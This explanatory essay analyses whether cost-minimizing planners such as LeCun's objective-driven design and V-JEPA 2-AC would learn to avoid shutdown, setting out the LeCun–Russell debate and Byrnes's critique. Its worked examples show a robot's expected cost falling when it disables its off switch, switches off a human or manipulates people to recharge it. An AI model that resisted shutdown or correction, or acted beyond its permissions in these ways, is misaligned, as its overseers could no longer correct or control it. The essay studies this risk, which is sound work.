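# Whether cost-minimizing planners acquire shutdown avoidance and other instrumental subgoals

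## How a planner that minimizes cost works, and what avoiding shutdown would mean for it

A cost-minimizing planner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest predicted total cost. The cost is a number that designers assign to states of the world, low where the task is done and high where it is not. Engineers have used this method, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants and steer vehicles for decades, usually with hand-written equations for the predictions. Newer systems learn to predict from data, much of it ordinary video. The best-known plan for building general AI this way is the objective-driven architecture that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed in 2022.

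AI safety researchers worry that a system given an ordinary goal may come to avoid being switched off or altered, although nobody asked it to. LeCun holds that a well-designed cost function prevents this, while others hold that competence at almost any task is enough to cause it. Planners are useful for examining this disagreement because we can write down nearly everything that determines what they do.

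### The planning loop

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a state, which is a list of numbers that summarizes the situation.
2. A search procedure proposes many candidate sequences of H actions each. H, the horizon, is the number of future steps over which the planner adds up cost.
3. The world model, the part of the system that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, works through each candidate. It predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and continues for H steps.
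4. The cost function scores the predicted states, and the planner adds up the scores for each candidate.
5. The planner carries out the first action of the cheapest candidate.
6. A new observation comes in, and the planner starts again from step 1.

Write $s_t$ for the present state, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $f$ for the world model and $c$ for the cost of a single state. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

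$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{H} c(\hat{s}_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+k} = f(\hat{s}_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat{s}_t = s_t.$$

The hats mark predictions. If the world model gives probabilities for several futures, $J$ is the expected total, meaning the average of the totals for those futures, weighted by probability.

Nothing that happens after step $t+H$ enters this sum. Designers can make up for that with a critic (also called a terminal cost), a learned estimate $V$ of the cost still to come, which the planner adds at the end of the horizon:

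$$J_V = \sum_{k=1}^{H} c(\hat{s}_{t+k}) + V(\hat{s}_{t+H}).$$

With an accurate critic, a planner that simulates only a few steps can choose as if it had simulated many more. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses something close to a critic, a learned distance to the goal, as the cost at the end of the horizon. The training labels come from recorded demonstrations. If a recording shows a robot getting from one situation to another in 30 steps, the shortest route between them takes at most 30 steps. The network learns from many such pairs roughly how far any situation is from any goal.

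The plan with the lowest cost $J$ is also the plan with the highest $-J$, so minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative. This matters because most of the theory about goal-directed systems is about maximizing reward. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) uses the equivalence directly. It shapes the planner's internal representation so that the distance to a goal equals the negative of a value function, the standard measure in reinforcement learning of how much reward lies ahead. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest expected reward, or the lowest expected cost. A discount factor, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive step, so that later steps count less. Many theorems use one where a planner would simply stop adding up costs at H. A real planner falls short of an optimal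 policy because it finds only the lowest-cost plan among the candidates its search tried, according to a world model that is somewhat wrong.

The planning horizon and the type of cost will both matter later. Most planners use a receding horizon, meaning they replan at every step and always look H steps ahead. Others plan up to a fixed deadline, so their horizon shortens as the task proceeds. Nine steps into a task with a deadline at step 20, a fixed-deadline planner adds up the cost of the remaining 11 steps, while a receding-horizon planner still adds up the cost of H steps. A fixed cost is a cost function that people set before deployment and that the planner itself does not revise. Operators can still replace it, and it can be learned. For example, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains a goal cost while keeping the encoder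 and the world model unchanged.

### V-JEPA 2-AC and its successors

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun coauthored, describes a planner that runs this loop on physical robot arms. The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with no actions attached. The encoder learned to predict the hidden parts of each clip as abstract features instead of pixels. The team then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a tabletop arm under human remote control. This second network is the world model, and it has about 300 million parameters. It predicts the features of the next video frame from the current frame, the position of the robot's hand and an action. An action is seven numbers that give the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip.

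To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished state. The encoder turns the photograph into features $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the distance between those features and the ones that the world model predicts for the end of the plan:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 .$$

$P$ is the world model run forward over $T$ actions ($T$ is the paper's letter for the horizon). The position of the hand is $s_k$, the features of the current frame are $z_k$, and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. The one difference from the textbook sum above is that the planner scores only the last predicted state, so what happens before then adds nothing to the cost.

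The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws many action sequences at random from a bell curve, scores them, fits a new and usually narrower bell curve to the best few, and draws again. After several rounds it takes the centre of the final curve as its plan, executes the first action and replans. In the paper's timed comparison, Assran and colleagues used 800 samples, ten rounds and a horizon of one step, and planning took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. One step moves the hand by about 13 centimetres at most.

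The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robots in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running ten trials per task in each. Averaged over both, it reached a target position every time, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations and that the team tuned on the same robot dataset, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. However, people had worked out the sequence of pick-and-place subgoals for V-JEPA 2-AC. It received two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, and switched between goals on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps.

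Assran and colleagues give two reasons why planning further ahead is hard. Prediction errors accumulate as the world model works from its own output, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) addresses the first problem with an upper bound on how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one. The bound grows approximately in proportion to the number of steps, though a given planner may not get worse at that rate.

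Work in 2026 has made considerable progress toward longer plans. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) stacks two planners. The upper one searches over coarse actions toward the goal photograph, and the first state on its predicted path becomes the target for the lower one, which plans ordinary arm movements. Given a single photograph and no human-made subgoals, V-JEPA 2-AC alone succeeded in none of its pick-and-place trials, while the two-level version succeeded in 70% with a cup and 60% with a box, in 50 trials each. The upper planner's horizon shortens as it replans, so it plans toward something close to a fixed deadline. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains all levels of such a hierarchy together and also reports better results than single-level planning, using a fraction of the computation.

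*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor, keeps the same distance cost and search but enlarges the world model to as many as 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given one goal photograph, the largest model grasped an object with a real arm in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The best imitation-trained model in the comparison, which took text instructions, reached 53% on pick-and-place and 0% on lifting. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) extends the approach to many-fingered robot hands, with a geometric cost written for each task. These robots are slow and drop objects, but their planning horizons are growing, and the planning loop has not changed since V-JEPA 2-AC.

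### Instrumental subgoals and shutdown

An instrumental subgoal is something that a system pursues because it helps achieve the assigned goal, not because it is part of that goal. Planners already find harmless ones. In one of the simulated tasks that Zholus and colleagues set, the goal image shows the arm exactly where it started and an object somewhere else on the table. The cost doesn't measure whether the arm touches the object. The larger models still produce plans in which the arm comes down, pushes the object and goes back up, because only such plans end in a scene that resembles the goal image. The purpose of planning is to find useful steps that nobody listed, so the dispute is over whether a planner would find that keeping itself running is one of them.

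The off state is the state a system is in after shutdown, when it can take no further action. Shutdown avoidance means choosing actions because they make being switched off less likely. A robot whose shortest route happens to lead away from its off switch is not avoiding shutdown. To test for avoidance, one can remove the switch from the world model and see whether the route changes. Modification means that the operators leave the system running but change something inside it, such as its cost, world model or horizon. A planner whose cost has been modified keeps acting, but to minimize the new cost, so the result may be no better than the off state when measured by the old cost. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its operators without working against them.

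It is easy to hear "the robot avoids shutdown" as a statement about a survival instinct, and a designer could in fact build one in. Suppose the task is to deliver something. The plain cost $c(s)$ is 1 while the delivery is outstanding and 0 once it is done. A designer who wanted a self-protective machine might use

$$c'(s) = c(s) + b \cdot [\text{the system is off in } s], \qquad b > 0,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The extra term makes being off bad in itself. With the plain cost there is no such term, and if the planner ever disables its switch, it does so because the predicted total came out lower that way. The search has nothing else to go on. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) says of the cross-entropy method in planners like V-JEPA 2-AC, the ranking of candidates depends on the cost alone.

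Before the delivery, the two planners may behave identically. Afterwards, the plain cost is 0 whether the system is on or off, so the first planner has no reason to do anything about its switch, while the second planner's cost still rises by $b$ for every step it spends off. The two also need different repairs. An engineer can delete the $b$ term from the second planner's cost, but the first planner's cost has no such term. Any incentive it has to stay on comes from the task cost together with correct predictions about how shutdown affects the task. LeCun has never proposed a term like $b$, and his critics do not say that he has, because their argument is about the plain cost.

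None of this applies to V-JEPA 2-AC as it stands. Its world model was trained on few-second clips of a robot arm at work, and its cost function compares one predicted scene with a photograph. A shutdown could affect its choices only if the model had learned the consequences of a shutdown and those consequences fell within the planning horizon, which was a single step in the timed tests. The question is about planners of the same design that have a richer world model and sum costs over more steps.

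### The coffee robot

The standard example in this debate is a robot that fetches coffee. A small version with invented numbers makes the arguments easier to check.

The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step until the coffee is delivered and 0 for every step afterwards. Delivery takes 10 steps. With probability 0.1, the operators switch the robot off before it delivers. It then stays off, and the cost of 1 per step continues until H. The robot can disable its switch before setting out, which takes 2 steps at a cost of 1 each and removes the chance of shutdown. The planner compares the expected total cost of fetching the coffee straight away with that of disabling the switch first, and carries out the plan with the lower total.

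A robot shut down before delivering the coffee still incurs a cost of 1 at each step because the coffee is missing. A robot standing idle in the corridor with its power on incurs the same cost. For the same reason, it makes no difference at which step before delivery the shutdown happens. If costs stopped accumulating at shutdown, the robot would minimize its total cost by pressing its own switch at once. The length of plans also matters when converting costs to rewards. Adding the same constant to the cost of every step preserves the ranking of plans if they all run for the same H steps, but it can reverse the ranking if shutdown cuts some plans short.

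The coffee robot example also assumes a better world model than current ones, one that accounts for the 10% chance of shutdown. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA each predict a single next state, and both were trained to minimize absolute error, which pulls predictions toward the median outcome. When the chance of shutdown is 10%, the median outcome is no shutdown, so a planner using such a model could leave the risk out of its calculation.

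The set-up does not fix the horizon H, so it leaves open how many steps the planner must sum over before disabling the switch becomes the lower-cost plan. That number may also depend on whether the horizon moves forward with each step or ends at a fixed deadline, and on whether a critic estimates the cost of the steps beyond it.

The example also represents the operators only as a fixed 0.1 chance of shutdown. Real operators switch a robot off for reasons, and they may well notice one that spends its first two steps at its own switch. A world model good enough to predict the operators would change the expected cost of both plans, though it is not obvious in which direction. The planner would also have to account for possible modification, because operators who can switch a robot off can usually change its cost function too.

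The operators could also change the cost beforehand by adding a penalty term, an extra cost for resisting correction. Penalizing the robot for the two steps at the switch is simple enough. It is much less clear whether any penalty could also cover the ways of making a shutdown less likely that the operators did not think of, and how large it would have to be.

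## The case that a well-designed cost keeps a planner controllable

LeCun thinks ordinary engineering can deal with problems like the coffee robot's switch. If a machine can act only by minimizing a cost, he argues, people control it by writing the cost well, testing the machine and correcting the cost when something goes wrong. He has built a company on this approach. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Observer, 2026, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*). AMI Labs' website describes systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he predicts that people will still be the boss of research systems more capable than they are. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had no concerns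 about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

### The cost module and its guardrails

The design goes back to LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that divides the machine into six modules. Perception and the world model play the same roles as the encoder and the world model in V-JEPA 2-AC, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. The other three modules, the actor, the cost module and the configurator, matter more for shutdown.

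The actor can plan its actions by running the planning loop with a receding horizon, or it can react, using a trained network that picks an action directly from the current state without running the world model or the cost. Planning is slow, so LeCun wants the machine to work out a new skill by planning and then train the reactive network to copy the result.

The cost module adds up two kinds of term:

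$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The $IC_i$ terms make up the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and learning never changes. For a robot, LeCun lists force overloads, dangerous heat, excessive power consumption and low energy reserves, along with social terms such as finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The $TC_j$ terms make up the critic. It learns from stored records to predict the later intrinsic cost from an earlier state, so the critic also learns any mistakes in the intrinsic cost.

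The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ come from the configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent uncontrolled drift toward bad behaviour. But the configurator could switch off a safety term by setting its weight to zero, without changing the term itself. So whether the machine's cost is fixed depends on what controls the configurator, and Meta AI's summary listed how to build and train the configurator as an open problem.

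Two years later, in the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, drew a clearer line between the task and the safety terms. A task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are immutable terms that score every predicted state on the way. In symbols, with $D$ for the distance to the goal $g$, $G_i$ for the guardrail costs and $w_i$ for their weights, the planner minimizes

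$$J = D(\hat{s}_{t+H}, g) + \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_i w_i\, G_i(\hat{s}_{t+k}).$$

V-JEPA 2-AC uses only the first term. In the slides, each level of a hierarchical planner also has its own guardrails, so a dangerous step would not be allowed just because the overall plan was safe. LeCun's example of hierarchical planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris, in which an upper level plans to go to the airport and a lower level plans how to get a taxi.

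LeCun supports this design with claims about how planners work, which anyone can check on a small example, and with predictions about what engineers will do.

### What minimizing a cost guarantees

LeCun's main argument is a contrast with large language models (LLMs), which produce text one fragment at a time. In the 2024 slides he supposes that each fragment has a probability $e$ of making the answer unacceptable. An answer of $n$ fragments then stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is about 37% for $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it overstates the problem for any system that can notice and fix its mistakes. LeCun's other objection, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that developers correct an LLM by training it further on examples, and people will always ask things that the examples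 did not cover.

A planner can score a whole course of action before it takes the first step. That is why LeCun called such systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" in a Paris talk in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. In a 2026 post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he went further, writing that the system must, by construction, fulfil the goal and abide by the guardrails. This argument has considerable merit. The search uses the cost at every replanning step, so a new guardrail takes effect at once, without retraining. The guardrail also applies in situations that were not in any training set.

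However, the search returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those it tried, which differs from "must abide" in several ways. One is that other costs can outweigh a guardrail written as a cost. Suppose a guardrail adds a cost of $w$ for every step the coffee robot spends within a metre of a person, and a shortcut through a crowded corridor saves 4 steps but takes 3 steps close to people. If the planner adds up the costs, as in the slides, it takes the shortcut whenever $3w$ is less than 4. If the guardrail is a constraint, which is how LeCun's 2026 post and AMI Labs describe it, the planner discards the shortcut before comparing costs. A strict constraint is hard to apply because almost every plan carries some small chance of coming close to a person, so designers have to decide how much risk to allow. The slides mention planning for either the worst case or the average case,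 and this choice could determine whether the robot moves at all.

The score is also only as good as the prediction, and a planner's prediction errors compound over a long plan too. LeCun's 2024 slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. A guardrail also can't protect something the encoder has dropped, though Meta AI's summary counts the encoder's ability to drop hard-to-predict details as a strength of LeCun's approach. When the actor reacts without planning, nothing scores the action before the robot takes it. The reactive network copies plans that satisfied the guardrails, and the copy may be poor in an unfamiliar situation.

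### Drives, subgoals and finished tasks

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a short Scientific American piece, "Don't fear the Terminator", that intelligence does not create a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long Facebook exchange that followed, which included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others.

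The comparison with horns is right that intelligence alone doesn't make a planner value power for its own sake, because improving the search or the world model adds no term to the cost. But this doesn't settle whether the planner would avoid shutdown. Russell argued that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stay on even without such a drive, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

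LeCun replied directly to Russell that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. This is correct for the plain cost, but LeCun concedes that the robot may have an incentive to preserve itself before delivery, and his argument covers only tasks that end. AMI Labs names industrial process control as one of its main applications. A controller that keeps a reactor at the right temperature never finishes its task, because it incurs a cost whenever the temperature drifts, for as long as the plant runs.

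LeCun's suggested intrinsic costs also include some that never end, such as those that would make a robot seek human company or be curious. Suppose one term adds 0.2 for each step without company. After the coffee is delivered, 100 steps switched off would add 20 to the robot's total cost, while 100 steps in a busy office would add nothing, so the robot would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. Setting the term to zero whenever the robot is off would not help, because in an empty building the robot would then minimize its cost by switching itself off.

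LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hard-wired objectives, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would show dominating behaviour. In a planner, however, a subgoal's weight is exactly the cost it saves. Suppose the coffee robot adds up cost over 100 steps. If it sets out straight away, it delivers at a cost of 10 with probability 0.9 and incurs the full 100 with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 19. If it disables the switch first, the cost is 12. The search treats this saving of 7 like any other saving of 7. LeCun is right that a hard-wired term can always be stronger, because designers can make it as large as they like. That is a reason to add such a term, but it doesn't make the subgoal weak in a planner without one. Orangutans may lack dominating behaviour because dominating others gains a solitary animal very little.

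### Costs that cannot go below zero

*Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* quotes a tweet in which LeCun responds to the fear that a machine built to maximize utility will "diverge". He wrote that engineers design only machines that minimize costs, and that because cost functions have a lower bound at zero, minimizing them can't cause divergence unless the designer is really stupid.

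Divergence means that the score can keep improving without limit. A machine that earned a point for every cup of coffee it delivered, with no maximum, could always do better with more time, more robots and more coffee. A robot whose cost is its distance to a goal cannot lower its cost any further once it reaches the goal. LeCun is right about this, but the reason is that the cost has a lower bound, so maximizing a reward that cannot rise above zero would work just as well.

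The bound limits how much the planner can gain from any plan. If setting out straight away has an expected cost of 19, no plan can save more than 19. This helps in choosing the size of a penalty. With a maximum cost of 1 per step over 100 steps, the task can contribute at most 100, so a penalty larger than 100 would outweigh any possible saving on the task, provided the planner predicts with certainty that it will incur the penalty. If the task reward had no maximum, no fixed penalty would be guaranteed to outweigh the possible gain.

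Limiting the gain from disabling the switch doesn't remove it. The plans that cost 19 and 12 both respect the bound, and the planner still picks the one that disables the switch. The incentive can even be stronger when the cost looks gentler. Suppose the planner scores only the last predicted state, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, with a cost of 1 if the coffee is missing and 0 if it has arrived. Setting out immediately then has an expected cost of 0.1, and disabling the switch first has a cost of 0. The planner gains at most 0.1 by disabling the switch, but the two steps this takes add no cost. Any chance of shutdown therefore makes disabling it the better plan, as long as the horizon has room for both jobs.

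The post that quotes LeCun's tweet makes a more general form of this objection. Trade-offs and limited resources often keep a cost above zero, so the planner still has reason to do whatever reduces it. Uncertainty has the same effect. A robot that has delivered coffee and is 99% sure it arrived still has an expected cost of 0.01, which it could reduce by going back to check. LeCun has a good answer to this example, because each further check would gain less, and even a small penalty for power consumption, which is on his list, would soon outweigh the gain. But a penalty that small would not outweigh the benefit of removing a 10% risk of shutdown.

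LeCun's 2022 paper allows costs below zero, since pleasure can count as "low or negative intrinsic energy". This matters little if every term has a lowest value, because the amount the planner can gain is still limited. A term with no lowest value would bring back the problem dismissed in the tweet.

### Robots of limited power

Zador argued in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that killing people would almost never be a robot's lowest-cost plan. He was responding to Russell's toy problem, in which a human might switch off a coffee-fetching robot and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button is the optimal solution to that problem. Zador objected that a real robot is not omnipotent, that people would retaliate, and that they could build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An omnipotent robot, he added, would have endless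 other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its switch. He compared killing people to solving $X + Y = 4$ with $X = 642$ and $Y = -638$, which works but is not the natural answer.

A simple calculation supports Zador's argument if the robot has limited power. Suppose the coffee robot needs two steps to attack its operators, and half the time they stop it for good. Over 100 steps the expected cost is $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 100 = 56$, far worse than the 19 for simply setting out. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's argument makes violence look unlikely, but it applies much less to a quiet two-step detour to a switch, which hurts nobody. Retaliation would deter the detour only if the operators were likely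 to notice and the planner's world model predicted that they would.

LeCun also proposed a fallback if the safeguards failed. A second machine, built only to neutralize a rogue one, would win every time given similar computing resources, he argued, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He offered no evidence in the exchange that they always do. The argument is about contests between machines and does not depend on the first machine's cost function. By 2024 the idea had become the "Good Guys' AI police". Bengio read Russell as worried that the defensive robots could also have badly chosen objectives, and would be armed.

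### What depends on the engineers

In his remaining arguments, LeCun predicts that people will build in safeguards. He wrote in 2019 that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He said we build cars with brakes because people would die without them. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher, agreed that it would be odd to give a robot the ability to kill people without guidelines about when getting a coffee justifies doing so. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people can make money by releasing systems before they are safe enough. The first problem would remain even if every engineer were careful. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a similar objection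 to the 2022 design, arguing that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that makes a highly competent system controllable or concerned for human welfare.

LeCun told Russell that no one can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be easy to update. His example was Facebook, his employer at the time, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both are right about Facebook, which deployed a bad objective and then fixed it. But its engineers could fix it because the ranking software did not plan to prevent the change. LeCun's reliance on later corrections assumes the disputed point, that a planner will let people make them.

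LeCun's own texts also differ on whether the objective can be changed. In 2019 he wanted a mechanism for adding new terms to it, and a part that handlers could train. In 2022 the intrinsic cost was not to be subject to learning "nor to external modifications", and in 2024 the guardrails were immutable. These statements are consistent if "immutable" means that the machine and outsiders can't change the objective but the operators can. The 2022 design does let people train part of the critic by demonstration, and in 2019 LeCun pointed out that we can physically modify a machine's firmware. On that reading, much of the design's safety depends on the operators' access, and a planner that could predict the effect of a change to its cost might have a reason to interfere with the change.

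Researchers also disagree about how much failure to accept as AI develops. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares AI with aviation, which became safe through careful engineering and regulation. In 2019 he noted that early jetliners lost wings. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned objectives, while Russell was not, given the stakes. He added that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react, which is where the comparison with aviation is weakest.

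In his 2024 slides, LeCun proposed solving the alignment problem by trial and error and by testing in "sand-boxed systems", which are closed off from the outside world. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed that year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes. The agents ran on language models, so the incidents are weak evidence about cost-minimizing planners, but they are better evidence about how reliably engineers can build sandboxes. If LeCun's diagnosis is correct, developers who had every reason to contain their systems failed to do so, and his method for getting the guardrails right depends on sandboxes that don't leak.

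## The case that any competent planner has a reason to avoid shutdown

LeCun and his critics agree that nobody should build a powerful machine without safeguards, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. The critics argue that a planner able to predict the consequences of being switched off will usually find that staying on lowers its expected cost, whatever its task. Designers would then have to counteract an incentive that comes with the task.

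### From the chess robot to the coffee robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gave an influential early version of the argument. Omohundro listed tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, and called them drives because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any plan that allows this scores badly against that goal.

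Omohundro wanted the conclusion to cover systems that have no explicit objective. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so would travel in circles, using up energy without improving its position. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults until it behaved as if it were maximizing a single score. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) is less sure that inconsistency does such harm, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them. This disagreement does not matter for a cost-minimizing planner, because its designers build in a single score from the start.

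The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argues that self-preservation is one of these aims. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often make success more likely by acting later, so it has a reason now to stay around. Bostrom calls this a reason and not a "drive", just as most people have good reasons to file a tax return but no inner urge to do it.

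In the best-known version of the argument, Stuart Russell says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Vanity Fair interview in which he went further than Bostrom and said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. This is too strong, because a robot that incurs a cost of 1 for every step it is switched on would minimize its cost by switching itself off. A robot whose task someone else will finish just as well also has no reason to stay on. Bostrom's "wide range" allows for such cases and still covers most of the jobs people would want a robot to do.

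### Russell's decision problem

Russell told LeCun that the point was "a simple mathematical observation" about a toy Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a list of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. Russell described his example in two sentences, and one way to write it out uses four states:

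- *Start*: the robot and a human are both active, and there is no coffee yet.
- *Safe*: the robot has switched off the human, and there is still no coffee.
- *Coffee*: the robot has delivered the coffee.
- *Off*: the human has switched off the robot, and no coffee will arrive.

The last two states are final. In *Start* the robot can fetch the coffee or press a button that switches off the human. If it fetches straight away, it reaches *Coffee* with probability $1-p$ and *Off* with probability $p$. If it presses the button, it moves to *Safe* with certainty, and fetching from there always succeeds. The only reward is 1 for reaching *Coffee*. The expected rewards of the two plans are therefore

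$$Q(\text{fetch}) = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 0 = 1-p, \qquad Q(\text{press, then fetch}) = 1.$$

Pressing is better by exactly $p$, even when $p$ is one in a million, and the two plans are equal only when $p = 0$. If pressing takes no time, a discount factor does not change the ranking either, because it multiplies both rewards by the same number.

With the same free button, the coffee robot described earlier would save 9 over 100 steps, rather than the 7 it would save by taking the two-step detour to its switch.

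The timing of the button press also matters. Suppose the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each of the ten steps to the coffee machine. If the robot never presses the button, it delivers the coffee with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. Pressing it after five steps raises the probability to $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, and pressing it before the first step raises it to 1. The best plan is therefore to press the button first.

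The calculation does not depend on what the button does to the human. An article in Scientific American imagines a robot that disables its own off switch "or even" exterminates anyone who might interfere. If both actions reduce $p$ to zero at no cost, they score the same. Killing appears in Russell's solution because his problem offers no other way to remove the risk. In general, the calculation shows that the best plan includes some way of removing the risk, if one exists at no cost.

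### What the result depends on

In this example, pressing the button takes no time or energy, always works and carries no risk of its own. If pressing did take time or energy, the robot would press only when $p$ was large enough to make up for the loss. If people noticed the press and stopped the robot for good with probability $r$, pressing would earn $1-r$, so it would be the better plan only when $r$ was smaller than $p$. Zador's objection that people would retaliate is a claim that $r$ is large.

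The reward depends only on coffee. LeCun's main reply is about this assumption, since a penalty larger than $p$ for pressing the button would reverse the result here.

The planner's world model also has to include the human, the risk and the button. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, bases an objection on this point. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its programmers defined, so more computing power will never lead it to guard its power cable. The objection is correct for a chess program but weaker for a planner that learns a model of the physical world, because that planner searches over every movement its body can make. V-JEPA 2-AC has no action called "disable the switch", but a sequence of ordinary hand movements could disable one. Whether the planner would ever choose that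 sequence depends on whether its model has learned what switches do.

Finally, the robot has a fixed objective that it knows exactly, so a human reaching for the switch gives the robot no evidence about whether fetching coffee was a good idea. Russell thinks AI researchers should abandon this assumption, which he calls the standard model of AI. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and leave alone whatever they are unsure about.

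LeCun replied in 2019 that the argument did not describe existing systems. He said that engineers trained these systems in advance to optimize an objective, and that the systems then carried out the task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not come up with a new strategy. He added that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine that could. In 2022 he proposed one. The kind of planner he now recommends evaluates its cost every time it chooses an action, which lets it find new strategies, so his 2019 reply does not apply to it.

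### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

LeCun's 2022 paper says which terms the cost might contain, so critics can check them one by one. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning brain-like AI, did this in 2023 in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argued that three of the proposed terms work against human control:

- *Hunger*, a cost for low battery charge. If the planner predicts that people might not recharge the robot, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them into it, or by getting into a position to recharge without permission.
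- *Pain*, a cost for damage or overload. People can cause these or fail to prevent them, so plans that put the robot in control of its surroundings score better.
- *Curiosity*, a cost that falls when the robot meets something new. People might not offer it enough that is new, and a robot that can leave has more to explore.

Each of these repeats Russell's calculation with a different term in place of the coffee. Byrnes thinks deleting all three would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all, and a goal that people do want, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentive to avoid shutdown.

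LeCun's list also includes terms meant to make the machine kind, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy. The paper doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guessed. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would freeze it and add it to the cost. Byrnes describes a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they praise it constantly. The network could rate this scene very highly. He doesn't claim that a robot would do exactly this, but he thinks some failure of this general kind is likely.

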